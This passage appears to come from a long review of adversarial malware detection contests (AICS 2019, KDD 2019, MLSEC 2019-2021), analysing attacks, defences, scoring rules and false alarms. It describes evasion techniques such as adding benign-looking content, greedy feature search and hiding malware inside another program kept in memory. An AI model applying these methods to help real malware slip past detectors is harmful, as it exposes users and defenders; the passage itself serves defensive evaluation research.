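Negative counts in the first version of the test set revealed that the samples containing them had been altered. Li and colleagues observe that a defender who can recognise altered samples may be able to build a separate classifier for them. The replacement file fixed this problem, but teams that had seen the first version still knew that at least some of the attacks lowered feature counts as well as raising them, because a count becomes negative only when someone subtracts from it. This knowledge helps a defender decide which attacks to simulate.

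The revised file still contained a less obvious clue. Li and colleagues compared the number of non-zero columns per sample in the training and test sets. The two distributions were similar, except that some test samples had more than 1,200 non-zero columns. Because the averages were close, they inferred that the attacks had probably changed few features on average.

This inference is fragile. In the example above, nine columns change, but the number of non-zero columns rises only from 9 to 12 because three columns drop to zero. Raising a count from 5 to 50 would not change that number. The test set also mixed altered and unaltered samples. If a tenth of the samples were altered and each gained 300 non-zero columns, the average would rise by only 30.

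Li and colleagues concluded that the revised file offered no simple way to identify altered samples. They describe checks for negative values and non-zero counts, but not for contradictions between columns. If the organisers changed columns one at a time, as the negative values suggest they may have, such contradictions could have exposed many of the altered samples.

The codes may also be easier to break than they look, because each call always has the same code, as in a simple substitution cipher. Someone who recorded the calls of similar malware could try to match calls to codes by comparing how often they occur, both singly and in pairs. Neither the winners nor the other two teams describe trying this.

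### Random corruption is a different test

Devine and Bastian corrupted their training data at random rather than trying to reproduce the hidden attacks. They set aside a quarter of the samples for validation and altered the rest, changing the 100 compressed numbers for each sample instead of the original columns. They picked some of these numbers, multiplied the non-zero ones by 1.5, and replaced each zero with a random value between 0.1 and 1. Each of the 100 numbers is a weighted sum of many columns, so inserting or deleting a call would not produce a change like this.

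In the test with corrupted labels, 20% of the labels were replaced at random, but about a fifth of the replacements would match the original label by chance, so roughly 16% of the labels were wrong. The table gives the validation accuracy for three of the ten classifiers.

| Classifier | Clean training data | Corrupted features | Corrupted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 92.94% | 92.62% | 89.31% |
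| Gradient boosting (trees that correct earlier trees) | 92.11% | 91.75% | 91.11% |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis (a bell curve for each type) | 80.50% | 68.86% | 50.60% |

The methods based on many decision trees tolerate bad training data well, while quadratic discriminant analysis does not. The difference matters because bad labels are common. When Li and colleagues resubmitted 54,829 supposedly benign Android apps to antivirus scanners, 12,496 were flagged by at least one scanner.

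*Intelligent Systems Design for Malware Classification Under Adversarial Conditions* (Devine and Bastian, 2019), the first version of the study, describes the aim as making classifiers less susceptible to poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. The 2021 version keeps the design but presents it as a defence against evasion attacks. The earlier description fits the experiment better, because Devine and Bastian altered only the training data. The organisers had published the labels of the altered test samples by the time the 2021 version appeared, so a direct test would have been possible.

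### Reasons for withholding names and files

West Virginia University calls the challenge data "redacted", but neither it nor UTSA explains why the organisers redacted it, and neither do the papers by the winners and other participants. Other datasets suggest possible reasons.

Safety is one reason to withhold data. *Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge* (Ronen, Radu and colleagues, 2018) describes nearly half a terabyte of data from more than 20,000 malware samples, which Microsoft released for a contest in 2015. The data included the programs' bytes and disassembled code, but Microsoft removed the file headers so that nobody could run the malware.

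Legal restrictions are another reason to release features instead of programs. In 2018, Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth released EMBER, the predecessor of EMBER2024, with features from 1.1 million Windows programs but not the programs themselves. They explained that copyright often prevents researchers from sharing benign software, and that commercial sample services prohibit redistribution. EMBER includes a hash of each file, a kind of fingerprint that researchers with access to such a service can use to find the original, but the AICS training file has no hashes.

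These reasons justify withholding files but don't explain why the organisers replaced feature names with codes. A list of named API calls can't infect a computer, and EMBER's features have names. Copyright is even less relevant to the AICS data, which contain no benign programs. The organisers may have wanted to hide which calls their recording software could observe, or to make the attacks harder to guess.

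### Real defenders know their own features

The main objection to anonymised features is that no real defender works with them. An antivirus company chooses its own features, has the files they came from and employs analysts who know what the calls do. Li and colleagues argue that the challenge is realistic because real defenders don't know an attacker's methods, manipulation set or altered samples. That may justify keeping the attacks secret, but not hiding the meaning of the defender's own measurements. The Android experiment suggests that a team with named features and programs could have done considerably better on the same attacks.

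The best argument for anonymising features is that it stops teams from guessing the organisers' attack. Organisers and participants read the same papers, so with named features both might choose the same harmless calls to insert. A team could then train on nearly the same changes that the organisers used, and its high score would reflect this shared background more than any ability to handle a new attacker, who may use changes that aren't in the literature.

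This reply is reasonable in general but weaker for the AICS data. The organisers made at least some of their changes directly to the vectors, and feature names would have given teams little help in predicting those. The codes also did not prevent teams from guessing the search method, because a search that follows the classifier's gradient works on numbered columns as well as on named ones. Anonymity therefore probably hindered the defenders more than it kept the attacks secret, though nobody has measured either effect. Organisers could measure them by setting the same hidden attacks for two groups of teams and giving only one group the names.

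## Attackers and defenders who could not see each other: the 2019 Robust Malware Detection Challenge

Abdullah Al-Dujaili and Una-May O'Reilly ran the Robust Malware Detection Challenge for a workshop at KDD 2019, a data mining conference. Competing teams wrote both the attacks and the defences, and the organisers' code included a key to the features. In the AICS 2019 challenge, by contrast, the organisers wrote the attacks themselves and replaced the feature names with codes.

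An earlier experiment had given them reason to distrust tests with familiar attacks. Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained five versions of the same kind of network, each on a different attack, and then tested every version against every attack. The version trained on an attack called dFGSM missed 6.4% of that attack's samples but 99.2% of the samples from an attack by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues. Even the most robust version, trained on a randomised attack called rFGSM, missed 5.9% of rFGSM's samples and 35.0% of Grosse's.

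In 2017, Google Brain ran a contest that set independent attackers against independent defenders of image classifiers. Verwer and colleagues, who include both the organisers and the winners of the 2019 malware challenge, believe that challenge was the first of its design, which may be true for malware. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that such a contest proves less than a mathematical guarantee but resembles real conditions much more closely than researchers' tests of their own defences.

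### The rules and the entries

The data describe 34,200 Windows programs. Defenders trained on 30,400 of them, half malicious and half benign, and attackers received the other 3,800, all malicious, to alter. Each program is a vector of 22,761 entries, each of which is 1 if the program imports a particular Windows function and 0 if it does not. Attackers could change a 0 to a 1 but not the reverse.

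According to the organisers' instructions, ALFA-group's *Robust Malware Detection Challenge*, defenders had to submit a trained neural network and attackers a file of altered vectors. Because the file was fixed, an attacker could not try something else after a failure. The organisers said they would score each defence by its F1 against the strongest attack, and each attack by its evasion rate on one secret model. In the end, they ran every attack against every submitted defence and scored each attack by its lowest evasion rate.

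The challenge received four attacks and five defences. Verwer and colleagues count these nine entries as nine teams, although a team from Delft University of Technology entered its method, GRAMS, in both tracks. Two of the other attacks, AGA and GwT, used generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates altered samples and another evaluates them. The fourth attack, ENA, also trained a network to generate the changes.

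Among the defences, AME-AT combined several expert networks, and RC chose at random between GRAMS variants and the organisers' baseline methods. NNWC and NNNN used networks without negative weights, so adding a feature could never lower the maliciousness score.

### How GRAMS works

A network's gradient describes the effect of small changes, such as raising a feature from 0 to 0.1. But a program either imports a function or doesn't, so an attack that uses the gradient to produce fractional values has to round them to 0 or 1 at the end, and rounding can undo the attack's effect. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) measured how much rounding matters on Android data in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*. One well-known attack on an undefended network succeeded 49.45% of the time with an existing rounding method and 100% of the time with one they designed.

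An attack can avoid rounding by adding one feature at a time, but this is slow. A good attack may need hundreds of additions, and adversarial training has to repeat the search for every batch of programs.

GRAMS, short for Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search, adds several features at once. It uses the gradient only to suggest which features to add, then computes the loss for the resulting vector of zeros and ones and keeps the change if the loss rises. It tries more features after a success and fewer after a failure, and stops when adding even one no longer raises the loss. For the defence, the Delft team added this search to the organisers' adversarial training code.

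The team built three versions of the search. The plain version stops at the first dead end, and another makes random jumps to escape them. The third restarts from feature combinations that are typical of benign programs and that most of the team's own hardened networks had classified as benign.

The team could not see any other entry, so it chose what to submit by testing versions of its own attack against networks trained on them. The restarting version evaded a network trained on BGA, one of the organisers' attacks, 90.8% of the time, but it evaded networks trained on the plain and random-jump versions 22.2% and 16.0% of the time. The team entered the restarting version as its attack and a network trained on the random-jump version as its defence. A network trained on the restarting version had a slightly higher minimum F1 score in these tests (0.878 against 0.863), but it had finished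 only 30 of 50 training passes and missed 16.3% of unaltered malware.

### The results

The table gives evasion rates as a percentage of all malicious samples. "Strongest baseline" is the most successful of three known attacks (rFGSM, BGA and Grosse's), which had full access to the network, while the four submitted attacks had no access to it. The last column gives the lowest F1 on any submitted attack.

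| Defence | Unaltered malware | Strongest baseline | GRAMS | ENA | AGA | GwT | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 99.9 | 93.9 | 84.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 | 0.000 |
| AME-AT | 5.8 | 6.3 | 44.3 | 29.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.670 |
| RC | 6.8 | 8.5 | 27.2 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.797 |
| GRAMS | 8.0 | 9.7 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.922 |
| NNWC | 10.8 | 10.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.917 |
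| NNNN | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.901 |

### A defence that passed every familiar test

AME-AT's results are the best argument for blind tests in these data. The known attacks had full access to the network but evaded it at most 6.3% of the time, barely more than unaltered malware did, and its F1 stayed at 0.917 or above. A developer who could test against only those attacks would have had good reason to be satisfied. The GRAMS attack, built without access to AME-AT, evaded it 44.3% of the time. That raised missed files from about 220 to about 1,680 out of 3,800 and cut F1 to 0.670, close to the 0.667 that a detector would score by flagging everything on a test with equal numbers of malicious and benign files.

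One possible cause of the failure is gradient masking, which Kurakin and colleagues describe as breaking the attacker's search without moving the boundary between the classes much. Attacks that follow the network's gradient then fail, but samples built on a different network still evade detection. The results are consistent with this explanation. Two of the three baseline attacks did no better than unaltered malware. Those attacks return the original vector when no change raises the loss, so this is the expected result if their searches found nothing useful.

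AME-AT may also have learned to resist only the additions that the baseline attacks tend to choose. A network that the Delft team trained on rFGSM had a similar weakness, although it used no mixture of experts. rFGSM evaded it 8.0% of the time, and the restarting version of GRAMS evaded it 61.7% of the time. Verwer and colleagues report no test of GRAMS with full access to AME-AT. Such a test would have helped to tell the two explanations apart, since masking should make the direct attack weaker than the transferred one.

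The published table also appears to contain an error next to this result. The organisers' own rFGSM-trained network and AME-AT have identical evasion rates in seven of eight columns, although their F1 scores under the GRAMS attack differ widely (0.519 and 0.670). AME-AT's evasion rates agree with its F1 scores, so the mistake is probably in the rFGSM network's row. That network's F1 score under GRAMS implies that the attack evaded detection about 61% of the time.

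A similar failure has since occurred on Android. PAD-SMA, a defence that combines adversarial training with a detector for altered samples, had kept the success rates of 15 gradient-based attacks below 16.55%. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed an attack for zero-or-one features, and it succeeded 94.56% of the time with no limit on the number of changes. They had full access to the defence, so this was not a blind test, but the result again shows that a defence can resist many related attacks and still fail against one that searches differently.

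### How blind was the winning defence?

The GRAMS defence had the best worst-case F1 of the five, 0.922, but that figure came from an attack by the same team. The team had trained the defence on a close relative of that attack and had tested a similar network against the attack itself. Only the other three attacks, AGA, GwT and ENA, were unseen. On those, the lowest F1 was 0.933 for GRAMS, 0.922 for NNWC, 0.921 for RC, 0.903 for NNNN and 0.778 for AME-AT. GRAMS still comes first, but by only about 0.01. AGA and GwT failed completely against every defence, so this ranking depends on ENA alone.

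RC used GRAMS variants, and it may have come from the TU Delft team, because the team's *Victory at the Robust Malware Detection Challenge* refers to its "defend-track submissions" in the plural. If it did, RC's 27.2% evasion rate under the GRAMS attack is not a blind result either. There is no such overlap for AME-AT, NNWC and NNNN.

### Attacks that worked only on an undefended model

AGA evaded the undefended network 94.2% of the time and GwT 100%, but neither ever evaded a defended one. Against the defended networks, both attacks did worse than leaving the malware unaltered. The GRAMS defence missed 8.0% of the unaltered malware, about 300 files, but caught all of those files after AGA or GwT had altered them.

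Verwer and colleagues explain that many of these altered samples probably lay far from any real program. Their extreme example is a vector of all ones, which would describe a program that imports all 22,761 functions. An undefended network has not been trained on anything like it and may classify it as benign, but a network quickly learns to reject such vectors through adversarial training. The organisers had suggested in their instructions that attackers train a robust network of their own and build samples against it. The Delft team used hardened networks, which may be why its attack succeeded against AME-AT and RC.

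The GRAMS attack was much weaker against a network it had not been fitted to. In the team's own tests, it evaded a GRAMS-trained network 16.0% of the time, about twice the rate for unaltered malware. It evaded the submitted GRAMS network only 4.7% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaltered malware. Verwer and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the unknown target, but they had also spent more computing time on training the submitted network, and the results don't separate the two effects.

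*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) isolates the first effect better by retraining a model with different random starting values. With ten bytes changed, samples built against one copy fooled another 35% of the time, compared with 90% when the attacker had the target itself. Building the samples against more copies brought the attack close to full strength, so not knowing the target is less of an obstacle to an attacker who can train several copies.

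Verwer and colleagues' table shows that attacks failed to transfer to the GRAMS defence and the two networks without negative weights, but the GRAMS attack did transfer to AME-AT, and so did ENA, with an evasion rate of 29.6%. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that attacks seem not to transfer between different defences.

The contest also tested only the transfer of finished samples. McFadden and colleagues compared this with the transfer of an attack policy, which an attacker trains on a stand-in detector and then uses to alter new malware, with up to 20 yes-or-no answers from the target. Across 1,764 pairings of stand-in and target, the policy's success rate was 82% higher, in relative terms, than that of finished samples. This suggests that contests with fixed files understate the threat from attackers who can query their target. It doesn't show that a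 policy would have beaten the contest's defences, because the targets in this experiment had not been adversarially trained.

### Unmodified malware would have won

An attack's score was its lowest evasion rate on any defence. The GRAMS attack won with 2.0%, its result against NNNN. As Verwer and colleagues point out, a team that had sent back the 3,800 files unaltered would have beaten it, because every defence missed at least 5.4% of them. Other ways of combining the five evasion rates give different rankings:

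| Attack | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malware | 5.4% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| GRAMS | 2.0% | 4.7% | 16.4% | 44.3% |
| ENA | 1.6% | 2.8% | 8.6% | 29.6% |
| AGA and GwT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Part of the problem is that the evasion rate counts malware the defence would have missed anyway. The total that McFadden and colleagues use leaves such malware out, and would have given the unaltered files a score of zero. But this correction would not have fixed the contest's rule, because adding a feature to a file never makes NNNN or NNWC rate it as less suspicious. They would still detect any malware they had detected before the attack. Every attack would therefore have scored zero against them, and all four entries would have tied for last place.

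The lowest evasion rate is the wrong summary for an attack because it measures only how the attack did against the toughest defence. A malware author only needs to get past the detector on the victim's computer. Defenders can't choose their attackers, so it makes more sense to judge a defence by its worst result.

A median would not have helped either. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), the plan for an image contest, used a median to summarise how large a change each attack needed against the five best models, so that a few extreme results would not decide the score. Here the extreme results were the GRAMS attack's successes, and unaltered malware has the higher median. The mean puts GRAMS clearly ahead, as would the 2017 image contest's rule of counting how often an attack fooled any defence. But the mean depends on which defences are entered. Three more defences with NNWC's evasion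 rates would have cut the GRAMS attack's mean from 16.4% to 11.6%, and seven would have brought it below the mean for unaltered malware.

Which defence wins can also depend on the metric. In the 2017 contest, the winning defence had an average accuracy of 95.3%. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a different team had the best worst-case result, with at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack.

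In the malware contest, the organisers declared GRAMS and NNNN joint winners of the defence track, GRAMS for its F1 and NNNN for its low evasion rates. Evasion rates alone are a poor basis for a prize, because a detector that flags every file can't be evaded. NNNN was not that extreme, but it did raise many false alarms, and the published scores show roughly how many. It caught all of AGA's samples, so there were no misses and F1 simplifies to

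$$F_1 = \frac{2}{2 + f}$$

where $f$ is the number of false alarms per malicious file. NNNN's F1 of 0.910 on these samples gives $f \approx 0.20$, and the GRAMS defence's 0.946 gives $f \approx 0.11$. The organisers' settings suggest that the test used 3,800 files of each kind, in which case NNNN flagged about one benign program in five and GRAMS about one in nine.

Verwer and colleagues suggest that someone choosing a detector for real use might prefer NNNN because it resists evasion. But both networks raised so many false alarms that few users would keep either switched on. If their thresholds had been set high enough for a false positive rate of 1%, both would probably have been evaded more often.

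Organisers could catch such problems before a contest by scoring a few trivial entries, such as unaltered malware in the attack track and a detector that flags everything in the defence track. If any of these would beat a serious entry, the rule needs changing.

### How much novelty the contest allowed

Only the attackers' search methods were new to the defenders. The organisers' training code already enforced the additions-only rule, so AME-AT failed against additions that it could in principle have trained on. A new kind of change might have produced a larger drop. Nine entries are too few to show how often a defence that withstands known attacks fails against new search methods.

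The organisers also shared only feature vectors, so nobody built or ran an altered program, and some of the successful samples might not correspond to working malware.

The rule against removals, however, made the attackers weaker than real malware authors. Verwer and colleagues recommend allowing attackers to remove or replace some calls in future. This change would probably weaken NNNN and NNWC most, since removing a call can lower their scores.

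## Live contests against submitted detectors: the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition

The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) used working Windows programs instead of feature vectors. Contestants modified 50 malicious files, and the organisers ran the altered files to check that they still behaved like the originals. From 2020, contestants could also submit detectors, which attackers then queried for about six weeks. If a detector caught a file, the attacker could change it and try again, which neither the AICS challenge nor the Robust Malware Detection Challenge allowed.

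### From open models to submitted detectors

Hyrum Anderson of the security company Endgame and Zoltan Balazs of the antivirus tester MRG Effitas launched the contest in August 2019. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* describes the first edition as a white-box contest, in which attackers received the code and parameters of three published models. Two were neural networks that read a file's raw bytes, and one of these could count only evidence that a file was malicious, like the NNNN network in the KDD contest. The third model used the EMBER features. The organisers set the thresholds so that every model caught all 50 files, but at those thresholds both networks also flagged more than half of all benign files.

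In the 2019 contest, attackers earned a point for each detector that each file evaded, up to 150 points. According to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, about 70 people registered, 11 evaded at least one model and two reached 150. Microsoft (2020) credits "dozens of other researchers" with high scores, which is hard to reconcile with only 11 people evading any model. Nobody had hardened these models for the contest, and attackers could test files on their own machines without limit, so the results are weak evidence of how well defences work against unseen attacks.

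Microsoft and the network security company CUJO AI ran the 2020 edition. Contestants submitted detectors by late July, and the attack track opened in August. Attackers now received only a yes-or-no answer to each query, as CUJO AI (2020) announced. The attacker with the most evasions won, with the number of queries as a tie-breaker. The defence prize went to the detector with the fewest evasions.

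| Year | Attackers' access | Detectors | Registered | Best attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Code and parameters | 3 from the organisers | About 70 | 150 of 150 |
| 2020 | Yes-or-no answers | 2 submitted, 1 from the organisers | About 60 | 150 of 150 |
| 2021 | Yes-or-no answers | 6 submitted | More than 120 | 196 of 300 |
| 2022 | No malware tracks | – | – | – |

### The 2020 entry rules

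To enter the competition, a detector had to flag less than 1% of the benign files and miss less than 10% of the malicious ones in a hidden test set, and classify any file within five seconds (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020, *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*). The time limit simulates a scanner that checks files before they open, but it leaves little time to unpack a file or run it in a sandbox.

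The organisers then chose 50 malicious files that all the detectors caught. Unaltered files therefore scored zero, which avoided the flaw in the KDD contest, where unmodified malware would have won. Each altered file had to leave the same traces in a sandbox as its original. This was a stricter check than the AICS or KDD contest used, though a short sandbox run can miss some behaviour.

Only two contestants' detectors qualified. PEberus came from the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, and the other came from SECRET, a security research team at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil. The organisers added a baseline model trained on EMBER, which every attacker could download, so only the contestants' detectors were true black boxes.

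### PEberus

*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes PEberus as a combination of diverse defences. It begins with the semantic gap, its term for the difference between what a classifier reads and what Windows uses. Windows ignores some parts of a program file, but a static classifier may still count the bytes there. An attacker can fill these parts with material typical of benign software, which lowers the score without changing what the program does.

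PEberus looks for such unused areas directly. In *amsqr at MLSEC-2021*, Mosquera (2021) credits the PEberus team with three checks that he reused in his own detector. They look for duplicated sections, extra bytes between sections, and extra bytes at the end of the file. A defender can build these checks without any adversarial examples. The checks don't depend on how the attacker chose the added bytes, so a new search method wouldn't get past them if it put its additions in the same places. But some legitimate programs also have extra bytes, and flagging those uses up part of the 1% allowance for false positives.

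PEberus also runs several models on different features, because a change that evades one model may not affect the features another uses. But if the detector flags a file whenever any component does, the components' false positives can add up. A detector with four components that each flag a different 0.3% of benign files would flag 1.2% in total and fail the entry test.

### Defences that remember queries

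The last part of PEberus is a stateful defence, which stores information about earlier queries and compares new files with it. An attacker who keeps altering the same malicious file tends to send a series of similar files, and a model that classifies each file separately can't detect the pattern.

When one of the models in Mosquera's detector, the runner-up in 2021, catches a file, the detector stores a fingerprint of the file's first section. Similar content gets similar fingerprints, and Mosquera chose the first section because attackers can't easily change it without breaking the program. If an attacker then adds enough benign material to get a new version of the file past the models, the detector still flags it, because the first section has hardly changed and its fingerprint matches the stored one.

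Most research on stateful defences comes from image recognition. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) lists ways around the earlier designs. Some designs watch each account separately, so an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. Others compare queries from all users, but an attacker can make successive queries dissimilar. Rashid and Such found such defences much less effective on Android and Windows malware data than in their original domains. Their own system, MalProtect, scores several signs of an attack, including how unusual a query is and which features recent queries share, and combines the scores with another model. They report that it cut the evasion rate by more than 80%.

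Two MLSEC entries, PEberus in 2020 and Mosquera's detector in 2021, had stateful defences before MalProtect, which Rashid and Such call the first stateful defence for malware detection. Rashid and Such evaluated MalProtect on feature vectors, whereas MLSEC contestants attacked the entries with real files.

A stateful defence can only record the queries it receives. SECRET (2020) explains that the team tested altered files in its own sandbox before submitting them. The team needed 741 queries for its 150 evasions, about five per evasion and 15 per malicious file. If the organisers counted each detector's check separately, PEberus received only a third of these queries, or about five versions of each file. Ceschin and colleagues suggest that five attempts might not even trigger an ordinary intrusion alarm.

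Memory also makes a detector's result depend on the order of the queries. The same altered file might evade the detector on the first day but be caught a week later because the detector has since caught something similar. The contest published only a total for each detector, and those totals don't show how much memory helped. PEberus used memory and won in 2020, but Mosquera's detector, which also used it, lost in 2021 to a detector without memory.

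### One team evaded everything in 2020

PEberus conceded 65 evasions, SECRET's detector 165 and the baseline 270. Quiring and colleagues report these results as relative evasion rates of 23%, 58% and 94%. The relative evasion rate of a detector $d$ is

$$r_d = \frac{\text{working samples that evaded } d}{\text{working samples that evaded at least one detector}}$$

The denominator must be 286, the only whole number that produces all three percentages after rounding. For PEberus, $65/286 \approx 23\%$.

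The SECRET team first added benign-looking material to the 50 files, which got 36 of them past the baseline and 8 past the team's own detector, but none past PEberus. The team then hid each malicious program from static analysis by placing it inside another program. After some refinement, all 50 files got past all three detectors.

SECRET's perfect score required 50 evasions of PEberus, so all other attackers together accounted for at most 15 of the 65. The 23% therefore largely reflects one team's skill. If SECRET had not entered, the same classifier would have looked close to unbeatable.

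### Six detectors in 2021

The 2021 edition ran from 6 August to 17 September and added a separate contest on phishing pages, according to Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021). Six detectors passed the entry test for the malware contest. SECRET (2021) reports that the organisers supplied a more varied set of files and banned the hiding method that had won the year before, in which a file writes the original malware to disk and starts it. The organisers argued that an antivirus program would catch the malware once it reached the disk. SECRET disliked the ban at first because real attackers don't follow such rules, but got around it by keeping the hidden program in memory.

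In 2021, no attacker got all 50 files past all six detectors. The top attackers got between 25 and 32 files past all six, according to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021). SECRET won both tracks. Its attacks scored 196 of 300 points with 600 queries, and Mosquera came second with 167 points and 3,004 queries.

| Detector | Evasions |
|---|---|
| SECRET | 162 |
| A1 (Mosquera) | 193 |
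| kipple | 231 |
| scanner_only_v1 | 714 |
| model2_thresh_90 | 734 |
| submission 3 | 1,840 |

CUJO AI reports that attackers made almost 90,000 submissions and that the best detectors missed less than 0.2% of them.

### Why 23% and 0.2% are not comparable

The more than hundredfold difference between the evasion rates of PEberus (23%) and the best detector of 2021 (0.2%) is partly due to how the rates were calculated. The 23% excludes files that evaded no detector or no longer worked, while the 0.2% counts them in its total.

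The total of almost 90,000 also seems to count each file several times. *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning Competition* (Ceschin and Botacin, 2021) lists the attackers' query totals, which add up to 86,860. Each query appears to be a check of one file by one detector. In the phishing contest, uploading ten pages to seven detectors used 70 queries, and in 2020, when there were three detectors, all four published totals were multiples of three. If attackers divided their queries evenly, each of the six detectors in 2021 checked about 14,500 files, and the winning detector missed 1.1% of its files.

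CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) gives a total of 5,654 checks for that year, or about 1,885 per detector on the same assumption. This makes it possible to calculate both winners' results in the same ways:

| Evasions as a share of | PEberus, 2020 | SECRET's detector, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Working files that evaded at least one detector | 65 of 286 = 23% | 162 of 1,840 to 3,874 = 4% to 9% |
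| Checks by this detector (estimated) | 65 of 1,885 = 3.4% | 162 of 14,500 = 1.1% |
| Checks by all detectors | 65 of 5,654 = 1.1% | 162 of 86,860 = 0.19% |

The first row has a range for 2021 because the published totals don't show how many files evaded more than one detector. At least 1,840 files evaded a detector, since that many evaded the weakest one, and at most 3,874 did, the sum of all evasions. Within each row, the two winners differ by a factor of about three to six, far less than the difference between the headline figures.

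Even within the same row, a detector's relative evasion rate depends partly on the other detectors, because the denominator is the number of files that evaded at least one detector, and a weak rival increases that number. Without the organisers' baseline in 2020, between 165 and 230 files would have evaded at least one detector, and PEberus's relative rate would have been between 28% and 39% with the same 65 evasions.

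An evasion rate based on all queries depends on how many of them the attackers waste. One contestant made 55,701 of the 86,860 queries in 2021 and finished third. If none of the 162 evasions of the winning detector came from that contestant, its rate without those queries would have been 0.52% instead of 0.19%.

Both measures also count repeated successes. The 286 files in 2020 were versions of the same 50, and an attacker who kept varying a successful file could add many evasions to a detector's total. It would be more informative to report how many of the 50 files each attacker got past each detector, and after how many queries. PEberus looks worse by that measure than by the 23%, because SECRET got all 50 files past it.

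### False alarms

SECRET's winning detector in 2021 passed the organisers' test with a false positive rate below 1%. In the team's own tests, it flagged 2.57% of the programs from a fresh Windows installation and almost everything in other collections of benign software. The team acknowledged this, commenting that "sometimes overfitting is rewarded".

Kaspersky, an antivirus company that entered the attack tracks, found the same problem independently. Its staff submitted ordinary programs, such as Notepad and 7-Zip, and the winning detector flagged most of them. Other detectors also flagged clean programs. Kaspersky suspects that the contestants and the organisers all used EMBER data, which would explain why detectors that had overfitted to it passed the hidden test. SECRET had complained in 2020 that the detectors flagged most of the benign Windows system files it tried.

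The low evasion rates are therefore partly due to detectors that treated anything unfamiliar as malicious. NNNN had a similar weakness in the KDD contest. Once detectors had passed the entry test, MLSEC ranked them only by evasions, so teams had an incentive to use their full allowance of false alarms on whatever benign files the organisers had. SECRET suggested letting attackers submit benign files too, which would penalise detectors for flagging them.

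### Faults and home advantage

MLSEC's infrastructure failed several times. During the last five days of the 2020 attack track, the system accepted every altered file as working, even if it crashed. Ryan Reeves overtook SECRET in the final hours, and the organisers at first considered him the winner. They discovered the fault only after he had sent in his solution, which the rules required winners to publish. The error could also have inflated the detectors' evasion counts, unless the organisers removed the broken files from those as well.

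In 2021, SECRET's detector ran out of memory and froze for part of the contest, and the system counted any working file that arrived during that time as an evasion. The 162 evasions recorded against it therefore overstate how often attackers fooled the model itself. Kaspersky had about 180 points before the sandbox check, enough for second place, but it finished sixth after some of its files failed the check. Its test system had differed from the organisers'. A contest without a sandbox would have counted those files as successes.

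Some attackers also had inside knowledge of the detectors. In 2020, SECRET already knew two of the three, the baseline from the year before and its own. The team itself produced at least 50 of the 165 evasions of its detector, which lowered its standing as a defender. In 2021, two contestants took the top two places in both tracks, which CUJO AI attributes to their knowledge of their own defences.

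That knowledge also helped against other people's detectors. SECRET built its 2021 attacks to evade its own detector, and every file that succeeded also evaded three of the other five. The remaining two caught only one or two of the files. In the KDD contest, however, attacks often failed to transfer to hardened networks. Shared training data is one likely reason for the difference, because most teams had few large public datasets to choose from besides EMBER. Organisers could reduce a team's advantage by not scoring its attacks on its own detector, but the team would still benefit from what it learned by building one.

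### A known idea in unseen files

SECRET beat the detectors in 2020 by hiding malware inside another program, an approach it had used in the 2019 contest and had published. The organisers' guidance also recommended some of the changes that contestants used. The defenders could have known the type of attack, but they had not seen the new files or the particular way SECRET disguised their contents.

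Training on earlier examples would not have solved the problem. Ceschin and colleagues retrained their detector with 594 altered files from 2019 and tested it on 50 files from their own 2020 attacks. The original detector missed all 50 and flagged 0.1% of the programs from a fresh Windows installation. The retrained one caught all 50 but flagged 78.54% of those Windows programs. Once the malicious part is hidden, the remaining features look much like those of a benign program, as in the toy example where malware and a messaging app had the same vector.

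This experiment used only one random forest, and another model might have achieved a better compromise. SECRET's figures for the same detector are also inconsistent. In the 2020 paper, it caught 88.91% of the altered files from 2019, but in the team's 2021 account it caught 0.31% of a set that apparently consists mostly of those files. A change of threshold might explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

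More sophisticated attacks did worse. Kaspersky trained a neural network on EMBER and followed its gradient to find changes that made malware look benign. The altered files also fooled other models it had trained on the same data, but five of the six contest detectors still caught them. The sixth was so weak that almost any change fooled it. In these contests, defenders coped fairly well when attackers searched for small additions in an unfamiliar way, but badly when attackers hid the evidence, which the KDD rules had not allowed.

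The same files also evaded some commercial products, although they weren't designed to. SECRET submitted its 2021 files to VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus scanners. On average, 73.15% of the scanners detected the original files, and 48.85% detected SECRET's versions. But VirusTotal's scanners don't always behave like the versions on customers' computers, which can also monitor a program as it runs.

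### After 2021

The organisers dropped both malware tracks in 2022. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) says the tracks "might come back in the future" and gives no reason for dropping them. The organisers kept the phishing contest and added one on face recognition.

The closest thing to a revival of MLSEC has been a university course. *Machine Learning-Based CyberDefenses* (2023) describes a small version of the contest at Texas A&M University, in which students attacked each other's detectors in 2023 and 2024. The Robust Android Malware Detection Competition of 2025 was a larger public event, but participants ran the organisers' code on their own detectors and submitted the results, so no live attackers could adapt to what they saw.

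## Laboratory experiments that withhold attacks from training

The result of a contest depends on who enters. In a laboratory, researchers can train the same detector with and without a given attack in its training data and measure the difference. Few studies do exactly this. The estimate by Li and colleagues instead comes from comparing two quite different experiments.

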